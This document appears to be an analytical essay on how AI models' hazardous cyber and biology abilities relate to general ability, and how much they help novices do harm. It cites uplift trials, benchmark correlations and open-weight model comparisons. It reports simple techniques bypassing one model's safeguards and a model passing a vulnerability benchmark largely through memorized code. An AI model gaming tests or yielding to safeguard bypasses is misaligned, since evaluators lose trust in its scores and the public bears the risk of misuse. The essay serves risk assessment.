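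|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 26 | 4 |
| B | −2 | 35 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 33 | 15 |
| D | 2 | 41 | 12 |
| E | 4 | 45 | 9 |

On the quiz, only B and C are out of order. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the exploit test they add up to 10, so *ρ* = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Model C might be a specialized coding model that is good at exploits but average at everything else.

The correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it would still be 0.9 if model E had answered 95 percent of the quiz correctly instead of 45. A high correlation therefore means that generally better models tend to be more hazardous, but it doesn't measure how hazardous any of them are.

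### Quizzes and exploits

The table gives the correlations, as percentages, that Ren and colleagues found. WMDP is the set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use to test unlearning. CybersecEval 2 is a collection of security tests that includes an exploit test.

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | −92.5 | −87.5 |
| WMDP, chemistry | −90.8 | −81.1 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | −88.4 | −86.0 |
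| CybersecEval 2, exploit test | −37.5 | −50.3 |

The minus signs arise because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer. On WMDP, wrong answers therefore earn points, so a correlation of −86 percent means that models with more general ability tended to know more about attacks.

In chat models, scores on the security questions tracked the general score more closely than did scores on seven of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate it. Those seven included the mathematics benchmarks. By this measure, knowledge of attacks was hardly separate from general ability.

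For the exploit test, the sign of the correlation is uncertain. Ren and colleagues state that they inverted the WMDP score, but they describe the exploit score only as a "vulnerability detection rate." They probably inverted it too, since that was their general rule. If they didn't, the more capable models did worse on the test. The size of the correlation is also uncertain. If all 26 chat models took the test, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to −75 percent, and it should be wider because many of the models come from the same few families.

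Still, there are good reasons to expect a weaker relationship for exploits. Most of the 12 general benchmarks are multiple-choice, as WMDP is, so part of the high correlation may be skill at multiple-choice tests. None of the general benchmarks covers programming, the skill that matters most in the argument about exploits, so the general score is a poor measure of it.

The weaker models may also have solved almost nothing on the exploit test, in which case their order would be due to chance. All the models date from early 2024 or before, when even GPT-4 could exploit few flaws without a description of them.

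In *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three older models 75 public multiple-choice questions about security. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from March 2023, got 74 right. Scores on this quiz had almost no room left to rise, so they can't explain why exploit writing improved so much in 2026.

General programming skill may not be a single thing either. *BenchScope* (2026) applied principal component analysis to individual tasks within programming benchmarks. One general component accounted for 50.5 percent of the variation between models on SWE-bench Verified, but only 16.5 percent on BigCodeBench. The next component on BigCodeBench mostly separated specialized coding models from general-purpose ones. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since a model can pass or fail a single task by luck. But *Quantifying construct validity in large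 language model evaluations* (2026) reviews similar analyses of whole benchmarks, and some of those also needed more than one factor, even though scores on different benchmarks usually rose together.

### Science and hazardous knowledge

The main part of FUSE covers biology and chemistry. Jin and colleagues gave 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions and sorted the questions by how closely they related to causing harm. Of these, 3,469 tested prerequisite science and 304 were hazard-specific. The researchers rated 138 of the hazard-specific questions as having "enabling or direct specificity," meaning they were the closest to practical use.

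The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | All 3,773 questions | 304 hazard-specific | 138 enabling or direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.6 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.5 | 60.2 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2 | 75.7 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 71.7 |

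Eleven of the 12 models did worse on the hazard-specific questions than on the full set, and all 12 did worse on the narrowest set, by an average of about 10 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that people who judge a model by its general scientific proficiency will overestimate its operational knowledge of hazards. For Kimi K3, the overestimate would be almost 15 points.

But the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the full set and the 304 hazard-specific questions was 0.93. For the 138 questions, it was about 0.83, calculated from the published accuracies. General proficiency therefore predicts well how models rank in their knowledge of hazards, but it gives only a poor estimate of how much each model knows.

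The lower scores may not reflect missing knowledge. FUSE counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, and in another part of the study, several Claude models often returned nothing when the conversation turned hazardous. Filters may have lowered some of the knowledge scores too. The hazard-specific questions are also milder than they sound. Of the 304, 137 concern chemical safety and 108 concern toxicology, both of which a laboratory safety officer needs to know.

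DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception, since its score barely fell. Its training data may have contained more of this material, or its developer may have filtered less. The small drop could also be partly chance, because the standard error on 138 questions is about 4 points.

### Ahead of the trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits, which is closer to the disputed skill than what WMDP measures. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

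Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which documents the current index, gives the formula behind it. A model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α* has a predicted score of

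1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score about 27 percent, and a model 1 unit above it should score about 73 percent. The same two-unit improvement raises a model's score only from 95 to 99 percent if it starts 3 units above the difficulty, and from 2 to 12 percent if it starts 4 units below. The same gain in capability can therefore raise scores a lot on one benchmark and only slightly on another.

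This is relevant to whether Mythos Preview's lead came from targeted training or from crossing a threshold in general skill. If the model had only reached the steep part of the curve, its raw scores would have jumped, but the index should have stayed near its trend, because the formula already allows for the curve. The index instead departed from its trend by 7 months, which suggests that something more was involved. But much of that departure came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, Anthropic's SCONE-bench and the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. Few earlier models had done well on the exploit tests, so the estimates of how steep those curves are probably depend heavily on Mythos Preview itself. If the true curves are steeper than estimated, the index counts part of the threshold effect as extra ability.

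The trend is also hard to estimate. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, a little under threefold growth per year. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and the institute couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster one.

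Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above what that trend predicted. Some of the apparent leap in security ability may therefore have been an early part of faster general progress.

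Epoch AI can compare a model's security score with its general score, and a higher security score means the model is unusually good at security for its general ability. But the method forces the security index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can reveal a one-time jump but not whether security skill has grown faster or slower than general ability over several years.

Another company's model has since gained a similar ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete exploits. The report came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

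SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed Western models on other security and coding tests. As with GPT-5.5, catching up fits either explanation, but the uneven scores are slight evidence of targeted training, because I would expect practice on similar tasks to produce that pattern.

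But Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, so the ranking of the top models means little. Fable 5's safeguards may also have lowered its score.

Open-weight models seem to trail the best closed models by more in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the security skill of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. On the general index, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The two gaps should be about equal if security skill were purely a by-product of general ability, so the leading companies may be doing something extra to improve security skill.

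But the difference is too small to rely on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of 4 to 7 months in security for two slightly older open models, which overlaps with both figures. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do, so the general gap may be larger than it looks.

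### More reading or more skill?

Even a perfect correlation between general ability and hazardous ability wouldn't show what causes hazardous ability. General ability may produce it, or more training text may produce both, because a larger collection usually contains more of everything, including biology papers and explanations of attacks.

Suppose one in 10,000 training tokens is about attacks. A training set of 2 trillion tokens then includes 200 million about attacks, and a set of 15 trillion includes 1.5 billion. A model trained on the larger set would probably do better on both general tests and security questions, even if general skill did not help with the security questions.

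The figures from Ren and colleagues fit this explanation just as well. For most models, they estimated the computing used in training as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Ranking the chat models by training compute instead of general score gave almost the same correlation with the security questions, −85.7 percent. Model size, amount of training text and general ability had all grown together, so the data can't separate their effects.

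A statistician would normally adjust for how much security text each model was trained on, but developers don't publish that. Training small and large models on the same text would remove the difference in training text, but it wouldn't fully separate knowledge from skill, because a larger model also retains more of it.

Removing text from the training data is more informative than comparing released models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general scores but did much worse on hazardous biology, so general and hazardous ability don't have to rise together. They do across released models partly because most developers train on nearly everything. If the developers of the most capable models filtered out hazardous biology, or used unlearning to remove the facts that WMDP tests, the correlation could weaken or even reverse without any change in what general skill makes possible.

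*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on the capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench by estimating a model's chatbot rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating. Forecasts like this can work whether security skill comes from general ability, more training text or practice, as long as developers keep increasing all three together. They would be least reliable for a model whose developer had left the security material out of its training.

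## How much a generally capable model helps people do harm

A model that is good at attacks makes crime easier only if people achieve more with it than they could without it. Researchers call this difference uplift:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with search engines and other existing tools.

For example, suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of producing a working exploit with existing tools and a 12 percent chance with a model, while an expert's chances are 60 and 75 percent. The expert gains 15 percentage points and the novice gains 10, but the novice becomes six times as likely to succeed and the expert only 1.25 times as likely. There are also more novices than experts. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts try once each, the model adds, on average, 100 successes among the novices and 7.5 among the experts.

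The formula leaves out speed, which may matter more to experts. If the model lets the expert make 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the expected number of successes rises from 6 to 15. With 10 attempts it would rise only to 7.5, so most of the gain comes from saving time.

### Why a test score doesn't measure uplift

How much a model helps someone depends on what they can do without it, which the model's score doesn't measure. A model that solves 60 percent of a set of problems adds little for someone who already solves 55 percent with a search engine, while one that solves 40 percent could add a lot for someone who solves 5 percent.

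Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that Mythos and similar models find, without using those models. The number of bugs a model finds therefore overstates how much it helps experts.

A model can also score well on a test by using an ability that is useless in a real attack. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code played a part in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted vulnerability by spotting what changed. This wouldn't help an attacker find a zero-day, because a zero-day is in the original program too.

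### Supplying facts and supplying skill

A model may supply a fact that the user couldn't find, such as the right temperature for an experiment. Or it may supply skill, by planning the work, debugging a program or explaining why an attempt failed. Filtering the training data can remove rare facts, but it can hardly remove debugging skill from a model that people want to use for programming.

A trial could tell the two apart by giving some groups all the relevant documents. Here are invented success rates for four groups of novices:

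| Materials | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| Internet and all relevant documents | 35 percent | 45 percent |

The model adds 30 points for people who have to find the information themselves, but only 10 for people who already have it. This would mean that about two-thirds of its help is supplying information and the rest is helping people use it.

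A filtered model would allow a more direct test. O'Brien and colleagues trained biology models that lacked certain facts but could use them when the prompt included them. If one group of novices used a filtered model and another used an unfiltered model of equal general ability, the difference in their results would show how much the missing knowledge helps novices.

### A trial with biology novices

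Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and knew Python, and each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task. The models dated from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

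Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. The table shows average scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 |
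| Coding task with DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 |

Assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the virology test, for example, the experts averaged 22.2 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use language models or ask colleagues, so their scores may understate what experts can do.

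The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 percent and the assisted novices 25.3 percent. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. This exception is less convincing because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

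Long-Form Virology, the last row of the table, is the one test on which access to models made no significant difference. The average score was slightly lower with them. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature. If models mainly supply information, one would expect them to help less in that case.

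That conclusion would be premature. The researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions and didn't give the models the paper, and some models refused to help. The researchers also split the 47 technical participants between several tasks and two conditions, so they could easily have missed a moderate uplift.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models also supplied skill. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify the participants' written answers and found that corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common with model access (95 percent interval, 6 to 67 points). The rates of independent research and explanation didn't change significantly. But only 12 percent of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, while 35 percent chose explanations of concepts and 25 percent chose finding information.

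A third possibility is that many novices simply passed on the models' answers, which they could do without learning either the facts or the skill. About 80 percent of those with access reported getting direct answers to key questions, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

The trial had other limitations. Participants knew which condition they were in, and those with access were more confident throughout. Safeguards didn't hinder those participants much, since 89.6 percent gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on physical laboratory work "an urgent open question." Gains on a computer may shrink in the laboratory, where people also need manual skill.

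### Novices in computer security

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes a study of people doing defensive security work with a language model. Participants improved most clearly at intrusion detection, where they had to spot attacks in tables of network data, which they had little experience with. The model pointed out relevant features, explained them and prompted participants to reason, so it helped with skill as well as facts. Participants also said they had learned a lot. An attacker might benefit from the same kind of teaching, but spotting an attack in a table is much easier than carrying one out.

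The best-known evidence about attacks themselves is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that engineers at Anthropic without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities that would let them run code on someone else's computer, left it working overnight, and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

The anecdote has no comparison group and no count of the nights that produced no exploit. Anthropic's engineers are also unusual novices, since they can program and know how to use the company's models. Still, few programmers without security training could write such an exploit in one night, so their chance of success without the model is close to zero. Because the engineers did little beyond asking, the uplift is almost equal to the model's own success rate. In the biology trial, by contrast, people had to understand, choose and combine the models' answers,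 and much of the models' ability was lost in the process. A model's test score therefore predicts uplift better when an agent does the whole task by itself.

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes attackers who already manage teams of semi-autonomous agents as they break into a network and spread through it. It cites two Anthropic reports of such work, one on "vibe hacking" and one on an espionage campaign that AI largely orchestrated.

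These reports show that attackers find the models useful, but not how many of the attacks would have succeeded without them. The espionage group probably had skilled people already, so that case is weak evidence of how much the models help novices. Anthropic can report only what it notices on its own service. If criminals run a model on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they do.

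### A model anyone can download

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which kept it from most criminals. Such limits lose much of their effect once another company publishes a similar model. GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), is the closest example so far. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

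Fasano and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic designed the tests, and it has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

Government evaluators have no such interest, and their findings support the claim about ability. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 about as good at security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never wrote an exploit by itself. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. An AI safety institute in Japan then found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

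CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results, but it found that they allowed help with developing exploits. Z.ai planned to offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions only to verified users, though it can't check who runs a downloaded copy as it can with users of its own service.

GLM-5.3 is still well behind the best closed models. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. CAISI measured 32 percent for Kimi K3, another open Chinese model. In Z.ai's timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks with a two-hour limit and Mythos 5 solved 181. With a six-hour limit, they solved 130 and 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 more.

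Open models seem particularly weak at long attacks. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the institute's simulated networks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once each, Irregular's best result for an open model. It refused none of the tasks.

Cost also affects how much a model helps people do harm. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work for roughly half the price. However, CAISI tested the model and found its overall ability closer to that of the older GPT-5.2.

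Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3* states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training," so more security texts in pretraining can't explain why its scores on exploit tests more than doubled. Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, which sounds like Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks. Both can be true if the training worked better than Z.ai had planned. In that case, we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from general coding practice and how much from targeted training.

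A freely available model can also lower the measured uplift of other models. Suppose a novice succeeds 2 percent of the time with a search engine, 12 percent with an open model and 14 percent with a new closed one. The closed model's uplift is 12 points before the open model comes out and 2 points afterward. Its developer could then truthfully say that it adds little, even though novices using it succeed seven times as often as those using a search engine. If each developer compares its model only with the latest alternatives, all of them can report small uplifts while the total uplift over a search engine keeps growing.

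### Defenders and the rest of the attack

People who fix software can use the same models. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Earlier, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues urged defenders to secure as much code as possible "while the window exists."

Carlini and colleagues expect models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix bugs before new code is released. They compare models to fuzzers, which feed random input to programs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of defense. The researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release models carelessly.

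Searching for flaws before attackers do reduces the risk of an attack but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a program has ten exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If defenders search first and have a 90 percent chance of finding and fixing each flaw, the attacker's chance of finding at least one remaining flaw falls to about 40 percent, assuming the searches are independent. It would be lower if both sides used the same model, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. But a fix protects only the computers that have installed it, and Mythos Preview has built working exploits from published patches.

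Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. In its view, keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle," so governments should put less effort into export bans and mandatory guardrails and more into securing government and company systems. This is a reasonable response to open models, but delaying access could still give defenders time to fix flaws.

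Attacks also need more than an exploit. Saxe describes a criminal economy with brokers who sell access to networks, marketplaces for attack tools and channels for moving money. Some attacks don't need an exploit on the victim's computer. The SocGholish network used compromised websites to offer malware disguised as software updates.

Suppose an attack requires an exploit and three other steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. If a novice has a 5 percent chance of producing the exploit, the whole attack succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time. A model that raises the chance of producing the exploit to 80 percent raises the total to 10 percent, so an improvement of 75 percentage points in one step adds only about 9 points overall. The gain would be smaller for a criminal who could already buy access to the target. If the purchased access worked 60 percent of the time, the attack would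 succeed 7.5 percent of the time without the model, and the model would add only 2.5 points.

Saxe doesn't find this reassuring, because most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task and an agent could help with several. If the model in the example also raised each of the other three steps from 50 to 70 percent, the attack would succeed 27 percent of the time. Many of those steps involve ordinary work, such as writing messages, running servers and keeping track of stolen files. The model could still help with that work even if a developer removed every exploit from the training data.
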